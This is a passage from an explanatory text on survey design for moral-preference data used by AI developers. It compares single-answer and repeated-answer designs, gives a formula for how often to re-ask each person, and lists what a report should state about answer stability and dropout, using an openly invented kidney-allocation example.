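| People whose most frequent of five answers is their usual one 98% of the time | none | 200 | 100 |
| Standard error of the rate at which two answers differ | cannot be estimated | 1.7 points | 2.3 points |

The second design would need about 620 people and 3,100 answers to estimate the share as precisely as the first. But the first design collects only one answer from each person, so the team cannot tell whose answer was unusual for them. The team also cannot tell whether people disagree with each other or are individually torn.

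The mixed design is the best choice for most policies. It measures the group's share almost as well as the first design and also shows how much individuals waver. If the extra answers come from later sessions, it also gives some idea whether the group's answer lasts, though 100 people are too few to detect a small shift.

The calculation changes if recruiting people is expensive. If recruiting a new participant costs as much as c answers, asking each person about √(cW/B) times gives the most precise estimate of the share for a given budget. If c is 10, that is three times. The formula ignores the cost of bringing people back on another day, which is necessary to keep a passing mood from affecting all their answers.

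A developer who wants to model individuals also has to decide how many of each person's questions should be repeats. Asking someone about five different pairs usually reveals more about her weights than asking about the same pair five times, but only repeats directly measure the noise in her answers. The larger kidney studies used a fifth of each session for repeats, which is a reasonable proportion for research on stability. A developer who mainly wants accurate weights could use fewer repeats, as long as some of them are close calls.

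### What a survey report should state

Anyone who builds a system on a moral survey needs to know whether its results would hold if the same people answered again. A report should therefore state:

- the interval between sessions, and any relevant events during it
- how many times each person answered each question, and what changed in the wording or order
- how many people switched in each direction, for each repeated question
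- the group's result in each session for the same people, with a confidence interval for the change and the smallest change that would matter
- how many people left at each stage, and how their first answers compared with those of the people who stayed.

The last item matters more than researchers might expect from their usual attention checks. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 of the 1,410 participants passed all the checks, but 823 of those who passed did not complete the three sessions needed for the analysis, so inattention explains little of that loss.

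The essential information for the invented kidney survey at the start would fit in a few lines (the dropout figures are also made up): "Of 130 people who chose between the patients, 100 chose again seven days later, with the order of the patients shuffled. Eight switched to Patient A and six to Patient B. A's share rose from 40% to 42% (95% confidence interval for the change: −5 to +9 points). Of the 30 people who did not return, 15 had chosen A."
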